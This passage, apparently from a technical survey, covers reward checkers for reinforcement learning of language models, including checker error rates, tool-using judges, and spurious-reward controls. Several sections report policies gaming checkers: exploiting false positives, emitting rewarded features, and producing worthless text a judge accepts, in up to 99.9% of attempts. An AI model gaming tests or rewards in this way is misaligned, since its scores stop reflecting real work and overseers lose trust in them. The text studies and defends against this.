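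This result is compatible with the case for a strict gate because the second signals measure different things. GRPO magnifies small differences in the second signal even when the checker rejects every answer in a group, so it matters what that signal measures. Brevity is little evidence that a rejected answer is nearly right, but a reward model for mathematics can recognize a correct answer in an unusual format. A strict gate is therefore safer when the second signal measures style, length or speed. Narrow bands make sense if the signal has been shown to separate right from wrong among the outputs the checker rejects.

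Tao and colleagues report that blending the signals without such bands made training unstable. *VeriGate* (2026) combines a checker with scores for individual reasoning steps. Adding the checker's verdict to every step score on every problem also worked less well there than a gated version.

### Routing by type of task

Routing avoids comparing a test result with a preference score. GRPO only compares outputs for the same prompt, so one prompt can use tests and the next can use a reward model without a common scale. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training similarly used rules for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for helpfulness. Tasks with nothing to run or look up might go to a judge with written criteria.

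The router can also make mistakes. The judge that Findeis and colleagues built first answers questions about each text, such as whether running code would help to assess it, and then selects a fact-checking, code or mathematics tool. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary language-model judge decides. On general chat and safety pairs, the system used the ordinary judge 73.9% of the time, and the system's accuracy fell by no more than about 2 points. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 wrong verdicts in which the system had used a tool, and in nine of them it had picked an unsuitable tool. For instance, it sometimes fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate response instead of the refusal.

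Routing can also depend on the individual question. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can use tools to zoom in, read text or count objects. To reward tool use only where it helps, they first sampled 16 answers to each question without tools. If at most half were right, they sampled eight more with tools. A correct answer that used a tool received a bonus of 0.5 on questions where tools clearly helped, 0.2 on less certain cases, and none on ordinary questions. When they gave the 0.2 bonus on every question instead, the model performed more pointless operations, such as unnecessary rotations, and its average accuracy fell.

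### Judges who see the evidence

Findeis and colleagues measured how often two GPT-4o judges, with and without tools, chose the better of two answers. The simple judge was instructed only to select the better text. The other, called ArenaHard, had detailed instructions and wrote its own answer before comparing the two it was given.

| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
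| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programs | ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Simple | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | ArenaHard | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On the factual pairs, the simple judge with tools also did better than the non-expert human annotators. Better instructions produced most of the improvement that web search did, so a designer should improve the prompt before paying for searches.

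The competition programs resemble the invoice example. The correct program in each pair was an existing solution from the dataset, and the wrong one came from GPT-4. Without tools, every judge did worse than guessing, choosing the correct program 26% to 42% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favored text from models like themselves. Running the code largely corrected this, even for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, which improved from 31% to 71%.

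Tools didn't help everywhere. On 116 grade-school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools reached only about 56% accuracy, and ArenaHard without tools was more accurate than all of them. On simple programming tasks, where judges based on GPT-4-class models were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, probably because the extra steps introduced errors. Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the fixed sequence of steps brought no notable improvement, and the ArenaHard version of this setup often failed to return a usable verdict.

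Researchers have since built tool-using judges for many other tasks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites 2026 work on competitive programming, medical reasoning, image generation and agents that operate a computer. But the experiments by Findeis and colleagues used fixed pairs, so they didn't test whether a policy in training could learn to mislead such a judge.

A judge who may overrule the checker also has to be more accurate than the checker on the cases where they differ. In the running example, the labeler and the test suite disagree on 560 of 2,000 programs, and the suite is right on 470 of them (84%). If only these disagreements go to a judge with tools, the judge reviews 560 programs instead of 2,000, but the error falls only if the judge is right more than 84% of the time. At 90%, the overall error would fall from 6% to 4.3%. At 72%, ArenaHard's accuracy with tools on the competition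 programs, it would rise to 9.3%. The 72% and 84% aren't strictly comparable, since comparing a correct program with a wrong one is easier than judging a single program. The designer should therefore test the judge on a sample of real disagreements before letting it overrule the suite.

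## Measure the checker's errors and predict their effect on training

The running example takes the test suite's two error rates as given. For a real suite, a designer has to estimate both on programs that the policy writes, because a suite that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's. The two rates give the Youden index J, which predicts fairly well how random errors affect training but can be badly misleading about errors that the policy can learn to produce.

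### Estimating both error rates

The designer draws a random sample of the policy's outputs and obtains a trusted verdict on each, for example from an expert without a time limit. Suppose 400 programs, each for a different task, turn out to include 200 right and 200 wrong ones. The suite rejected 4 of the right programs and accepted 20 of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate (FNR) is then 2%, the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10%, and J is 1 − 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.88. An approximate 95% interval is

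J ± 1.96 √( FPR(1 − FPR)/n_wrong + FNR(1 − FNR)/n_right ),

where n_wrong and n_right are the numbers of wrong and right programs in the sample. Here it runs from 0.83 to 0.93.

The formula fails when the sample contains very few errors. With none, it gives an interval of zero width. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no mistakes in 100 verdicts by a language-model judge and concluded only that the error rate was at most 3%. A judge with a 3% error rate would make no mistakes in 100 verdicts about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

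On harder tasks, where only 10% of programs are right, a sample of 400 contains only about 40 right programs. If the suite rejects none of them, its false-negative rate could still be as high as 7%. The designer can take a larger sample, or sample accepted and rejected programs separately and weight the results. If the suite accepts a share a of all programs, a share w of the accepted ones is wrong and a share v of the rejected ones is right, then

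FPR = aw / (aw + (1 − a)(1 − v)).

On the hard tasks, a is 18.8%, w is 48% and v is 0.25%, which gives a false-positive rate of 10%, the same as on the easier tasks.

Several outputs for one task give less information about a checker's errors than the same number of outputs for different tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, eight programs for each of 50 tasks would give only about as much information as 85 programs, each for a different task (400 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the question, but taking one output per task avoids having correlated outputs from the same task.

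### Error rates change during training

A checker's error rates can change even if the checker doesn't, because the policy starts to make different mistakes. Suppose the suite always catches nine-tenths of the initial model's wrong programs and never catches the rest. The table shows two possible outcomes of training, per 1,000 programs.

| Stage | Right | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | False-positive rate | J |
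|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 0.88 |
| The policy unlearns most detectable mistakes | 900 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.48 |
| The policy learns to make undetectable mistakes | 500 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 0.08 |

The false-positive rate rises in both cases, even though in the first the policy has improved and the suite accepts no more wrong programs than before. The designer should therefore also track accepted wrong programs as a share of all programs, which stays at 5% in the harmless case and reaches 45% in the harmful one.

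In a study Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier that judged answers without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. J can't be higher than the share of wrong answers rejected, so it was at most 0.17 for the stronger models. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The study compared different models instead of following one through training, and it is still unclear whether checkers with an answer key drift as much. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates at the start and end of training. Measuring them at intermediate points too lets the designer stop a run before it does much damage.

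### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how random checker errors affect GRPO. Take one task, and let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program. The checker accepts right programs with probability TPR (the true-positive rate, or 1 − FNR) and wrong ones with probability FPR, so J = TPR − FPR. The average reward is

q = (1 − p) TPR + p FPR = TPR − Jp.

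Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these average advantages:

- right programs: (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ
- wrong programs: (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ.

To see how this changes p, write p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is a score that training adjusts. A wrong program comes up with probability p and moves z by (1 − p) times its advantage. A right program comes up with probability 1 − p and moves z by −p times its advantage. With a learning rate η, the average change in z is therefore −η p(1 − p) J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

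dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is above zero, wrong programs become rarer. If J is zero, their frequency does not change systematically, and if J is negative, they come to dominate.

The size of J affects the speed, but so does σ. The table shows the gap J/σ for the running example.

| Share of programs that are right | Perfect checker (J = 1) | Test suite (J = 0.88) | Human labels (J = 0.50) |
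|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.25 | 1.09 |

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker. That matches the first row, but on the hard tasks, training with the labels would take about three times as many steps at first.

The formula also explains why training with the suite can still improve the model on the hard tasks, where 48% of rewarded programs are wrong. On these tasks, right programs have an average advantage of +2.03 and wrong ones have −0.23, because most wrong programs fail the tests. The wrong programs that pass get a positive advantage, but if the suite's errors are random, the next wrong program of the same kind will probably fail.

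This last step relies on the central assumption that the checker's errors depend only on whether the output is correct. Rad and colleagues also assume small updates and enough samples for averages to be reliable. The policy must write a correct program at least occasionally, since training can't make a program more likely if the policy never writes it.

The basic result also leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, training stops at a point where the pull back towards the starting model balances the push from the rewards. If the starting model is wrong half the time and β is the strength of the penalty, that point satisfies

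β ln((1 − p)/p) = η (J/σ) p(1 − p).

With β at one-tenth of η, the policy would end up wrong 7% of the time with a perfect checker, 9% with the suite and 18% with the labels. More training would not close these gaps, so with a penalty, J affects the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the tests on each program and flipped some verdicts at random to produce the chosen error rates. They used GRPO to compare eight programs per problem, with no drift penalty, and did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. Accuracy is the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

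| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

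In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that errors should disappear faster when the checker makes only false positives. Their formula for the gap fits better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When most programs are wrong, a checker that accepts 70% of the wrong ones gives most programs the same reward, so the few right programs hardly stand out.

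### How much random error a model tolerates

Some models learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, giving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.85% without the noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. J can also understate what a model gains, since some Qwen models have improved with entirely random rewards.

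Errors in single outputs can also hurt training more than errors that affect whole groups. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because, when all eight programs in a group are right, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal and the model learns nothing from the group, but reversing one reward gives a right program an advantage of −2.65. At a 10% error rate, at least one of eight rewards is reversed 57% of the time.

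### Errors tied to a feature of the output

Two suites can have the same J but different exploitable errors. Suppose each accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 2% of right ones, so both have a J of 0.88. The wrong programs that the first suite accepts have feature A, and those that the second accepts have feature B.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs with the feature | 20% | 6.25% |
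| Share of those programs that are wrong | 25% | 80% |
| Accepted wrong programs, as a share of all programs | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy if every program had the feature | 75% | 20% |

The last row assumes that programs with the feature stay as good or bad as they were before training. In both cases, a wrong program with the feature gets the same advantage as a right one, so training favors the feature. Moving towards A improves the model somewhat, while moving towards B makes it worse. Once every program has the feature and passes, the rewards are equal, so training doesn't correct the remaining mistakes.

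Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where the exact answer is always known. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added specific errors to the checker and measured both true accuracy and reward.

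| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer with a word that tends to accompany sound working | Stops improving too early |
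| Accepts any answer with a word that tends to accompany faulty working | Collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for the first word and 0.6% for the second, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The second word led the model to work in a different way that produced arbitrary numbers, and the checker rewarded all of them.

Egashira and colleagues use the conditional advantage to predict which features are dangerous. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that outputs with the feature would have if the checker made no mistakes. If half of the programs in a group are right, a right program has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Feature A then has a conditional advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and feature B has 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.6.

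They repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as the feature. Common features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common features with a positive one led to an early plateau. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before they did harm. Rare features with a positive one often spread, because the model produced them more often as it learned to answer correctly.

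A checker with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, accuracy leveled off early. They then limited the error to one side, which halved the range of accepted mistakes. The initial false-positive rate fell, but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

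Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful than systematic false positives because the policy gains nothing by triggering them. In an extreme test on arithmetic, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 100%. The models soon changed the form of their answers and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. Models can't recover this way if the checker rejects every possible answer to a type of question, because no right answer earns a reward.

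These experiments used two fairly small models, simple arithmetic and errors the researchers chose. Checkers with natural errors have produced similar failures, but not always. Zhang's leaky tests, for instance, raised the training reward without noticeably harming accuracy on new tasks.

### How far gaming can move a score

A policy games a checker when it earns rewards through the checker's errors instead of by doing the task, and its score can then be almost meaningless. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which a model ended up gaming the evaluation in 99.9% of its attempts, while only 1.2% of its programs were correct. In another experiment, the rewards came from a language-model judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became worthless text that the judge accepted.

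Such failures are hard to predict from one run because they can depend on the random seed. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, although only the seed differed. Most of the five settled on one kind of worthless output within about 170 steps.

To exploit a checker's error, the policy also has to find it. In one set of experiments in the survey, only two of eight models learned to game the check through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained gaming. Two of the six began gaming within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true accuracy collapsed. A separate test of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks found gaming in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model.

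### Correcting for known error rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways to adjust the update when the designer knows the error rates. The backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

The forward correction replaces the advantage with a weight that depends only on the false-negative rate: FNR for an accepted output and FNR − 1 for a rejected one. For the test suite in the running example, this gives:

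| Signal | Accepted program | Rejected program | Average for right programs | Average for wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Backward correction | 1.02 | −0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.88 |

The backward correction makes the average reward correct for both right and wrong programs. The forward correction, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes right programs, but it penalizes wrong ones. Since the probabilities of all programs add up to 1, making wrong programs less likely makes right ones more likely.

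Backward correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small. At J = 0.1, the difference between the values for a pass and a fail grows from 1 to 10, which also magnifies random variation. Forward correction avoids the division and doesn't need the false-positive rate, which is often harder to estimate.

Standard GRPO would cancel both corrections because they only shift or rescale the rewards, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a group where two of eight programs pass, the advantages would still be +1.73 for the passing programs and −0.58 for the failing ones. The researchers therefore insert the corrected values after this normalization and scale them by a fixed or slowly changing number.

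Neither correction can identify which accepted programs are wrong. When errors are random and J is positive, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, so the corrections mainly change its size. Part of their measured benefit may come from dropping GRPO's usual scaling.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the researchers send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model finds that 5 of 60 sampled rejections are correct. That suggests about 50 wrong rejections among the 600 and a false-negative rate of 50/(400 + 50) = 11%. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer is right and that the language model makes no mistakes.

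The table compares average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Review only" means that answers the small model approved also earned a reward, without any correction to the update.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Review only | Review and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
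| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised the results with the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The gains were much larger in a test with artificial errors, where the false-positive rate was 20% and the false-negative rate was 5% or 45%, depending partly on the answer's format. The average fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without correction, but rose to 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the drop without correction is another case that the theory of random errors doesn't explain.

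### When the wrong answers are the model's own

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys made from a model's own mistakes. With half of the keys wrong, they gave the correction the true error rates, which a designer would normally have to estimate. It still did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. The correction and four other modified algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with correct keys.

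J differs between questions. It can be close to 1 where the answer key is right, but it is negative where the key repeats the model's mistake, because the checker then rejects every right answer and accepts that mistake. Average J over all questions can therefore be positive while training still pushes the model towards wrong answers on some of them. A correction based on average error rates can't reverse the direction of training on just those questions.

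Mistakes by human annotators caused similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected the errors in 600 tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query. Models trained on the original tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. Adjusting the training algorithm with the forward correction didn't help, and models trained that way on the original tasks still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower.

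### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is training reward that rises without a matching rise in an independent score. When Zhu and Kang trained a model only on wrong answer keys, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, but its final accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower. The reward was higher because the model already tended to give those wrong answers.

The initial error rates show what accuracy the reward should correspond to. Since the average reward is q = FPR + J × accuracy,

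accuracy = (q − FPR) / J.

If the suite accepts 90% of programs late in training, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.90 − 0.10)/0.88 = 91%. Suppose a trusted check of 200 programs from this stage finds only 70% right, with a margin of about 6 points. Then the old error rates no longer apply. If the suite still accepts 98% of right programs, they account for 68.6 of the 90 points. Accepted wrong programs account for the other 21.4, up from 5 before, so the policy is producing more of them. The false-positive rate has risen from 10% to 71%, and J has fallen to 0.27.

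The independent score must not come from the suite that gives the reward, or the score and the reward will rise together. The designer should also look at results for each type of task, since a collapse on a few types can go unnoticed in the average.

### Remedies

Using a correct checker for some training steps can reduce the harm done by a faulty one. Egashira and colleagues found that when they switched to a correct checker every tenth step, most runs that had plateaued early were only delayed. The run that had collapsed needed it every second step. With most checker errors, the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then gave every output the same reward, so the model learned only from the steps that used the correct checker.

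A trusted check on every second step may cost too much if it requires an expert. The designer can instead use the trusted verdicts to find which wrong outputs the checker accepts, then repair the tests or answer keys responsible. Gupta and Joshi describe an evaluation of tool-using models in which repairing the graders reduced gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without lowering task success.

Repairing a checker rarely removes all of its errors. In another study in the survey, researchers retrained a judge on the false positives they had found. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed before collapsed again. But a new search still found inputs for which the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defense against exploitable errors during training, each on one task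 or a few models.

After repairing the checker, the designer should measure both error rates again, because a stricter test can start rejecting correct programs. It is also safer to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the false positives became more common, since the policy may otherwise keep the behaviors that the old checker rewarded.

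## Test whether the gain came from the checker

A checker can be accurate and still contribute little to the gain from training. During reinforcement learning, a model also adapts to the prompt, learns to put its answers where the script reads them, and settles on one of the methods it already had. Each of these changes can raise the score regardless of the checker's verdicts. To measure what the verdicts contributed, the designer has to repeat the training without them.

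### Random rewards that raised the score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards, using GRPO and keeping the other settings the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems.

| Reward | Answers that earn a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answer key | Those that match the right answer | 29.1 |
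| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer key | Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Training with the true answer key gained 29.1 points, while the same training with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, gained 21.4. Correct verdicts therefore added only 7.7 points. Without the random-reward run, a researcher would have credited the checker with the whole gain.

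Other model families behaved differently. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with the true key, and most of the Llama models stayed the same or got worse with random rewards. Results also varied by benchmark. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and the true key raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the true key had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

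Part of the gain came from a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted the output, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Using code for every problem with the same success rate would have raised its score by 11.5 points. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also gained 15 points without training by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

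### Six controls

1. **Random reward.** Train a copy of the starting model on the same prompts with the same settings, but assign the rewards by chance. Use several random seeds and compare averages. Random rewards took longer to have an effect than the others in the experiment above, so the control shouldn't stop early.
2. **Format reward.** Train another copy that earns a reward for any answer in the required format, right or wrong.
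3. **New problems.** Test on problems that people wrote after the model's training data ended, or generate fresh ones.
4. **Second model family.** Repeat both the main run and the random-reward run on a model from another developer.
5. **Independent scorer.** Score the model before and after training with a checker that played no part in the reward.
6. **Many attempts.** Report how often the model succeeds at least once in many attempts, as well as on the first.

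Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol that includes most of these. None of these compares the checker with human labels, which requires training another copy of the model on those labels.

The independent score is useful only if the starting model is tested fairly. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same experiments, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template greatly lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training.

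### Clipping

The theory of random checker errors predicts no systematic change when rewards say nothing about correctness. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains.

Clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO, limits how far a token's probability can move while the algorithm reuses a batch of outputs. If the limit is 20%, the algorithm ignores rewards for a token whose probability has already risen by more than 20%, and penalties for one whose probability has already fallen by more than 20%. It still applies rewards and penalties that would move the probability back toward its starting value.

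Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its lower limit, 0.4, and its upper limit, 0.6, and the effects of the two limits roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 can reach only its lower limit, which favors increases, because its upper limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely, which would strengthen an existing habit such as writing code.

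Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, and the steady rise in accuracy and code use did not appear within 650 steps. But the runs without clipping varied a lot between seeds, and some improved by chance. In the first version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism open, but in the February 2026 revision they give clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes outputs less varied, which alone doesn't guarantee better answers.

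### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text. The table shows how often each model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
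| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen got 2% right and Llama got 1%. This is strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen MATH-500, but it doesn't prove that memory caused the gain from random rewards.

To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on 700 of each kind. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the similar hypothesis that such training makes the model look up stored answers instead of reasoning.

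But the arithmetic problems aren't just newer than MATH-500. They also involve long decimals, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, unlike the usual pass/fail check. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions. The model couldn't have done that by memorizing answers alone, though it might have memorized the method.

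### Model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. They attribute gains from random rewards to the model's accuracy, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce. But an accurate model also writes more right answers for random rewards to penalize. Shao and colleagues make this objection to the simpler claim that random rewards work because most rewarded answers are right. They point out that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so most penalized answers are right as well.

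The newest experiments suggest that none of the three explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one trained on 5 billion more tokens of more carefully selected text. They had each version write answers to generated math problems, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

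| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong answers that happen to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation. Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the problems were new. The later version's extra training text included material focused on particular tasks, so it may well have been trained on this type of problem.

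The averages are a better guide than the best runs, because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. The spread also shows why a random-reward control needs several seeds, since a designer who ran only one and got the 80% run would conclude that the checker was worthless.

Mao, Yu and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt alone can therefore steer a model towards a skill it already has, even when the training includes no solvable problems or meaningful rewards.

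Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models. A designer can use a random-reward control without settling it. Clipping, contamination and model strength affect both the control run and the main run, so an average difference between them still reflects the checker's verdicts.

### How little a pass or fail conveys

A pass or fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, and much less if the result is predictable. For a model with success rate p, the maximum is the entropy h(p). At p = 10%, a pass conveys log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits and a failure conveys 0.15 bits, but only one attempt in ten passes, so the average is 0.47 bits. Showing the model the answer would convey log₂(1/p) bits if only one answer is right.

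| Success rate | Information in a verdict | Information in the right answer | Attempts per success | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 10 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 10 bits | 1,000 | 0.8% |

These figures assume a perfect checker. Verdicts from an imperfect one convey less.

On this view, training with a checker looks very inefficient, because the model may write tens of thousands of tokens for a single verdict, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction at every token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics during training, even though the 5.3 million verdicts on the accuracy of its answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

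One explanation for this success is that the few bits all concern the task. Most of the information in ordinary text concerns things like which of two synonyms the writer chose, which has little to do with solving the problem. Pre-training has also already taught the model most of what it needs. Selecting one of 1,024 existing ways of working takes only 10 bits, while learning a language from pass or fail verdicts would take an enormous number. This would explain why the method works well on strong starting models and poorly from scratch. The explanation is hard to test directly because it's unclear how many bits separate one way of working from another.

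The random rewards contained no information about correctness, but the score still rose by 21.4 points. So the bit count limits what a model can learn from the checker, but not how much its score can change during training.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training only selects among existing skills, it should make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k before and after training. The following invented example uses two problems.

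| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5% | 45% |
| Average pass@1,000 | 82% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve B. With enough attempts, the starting model overtakes it.

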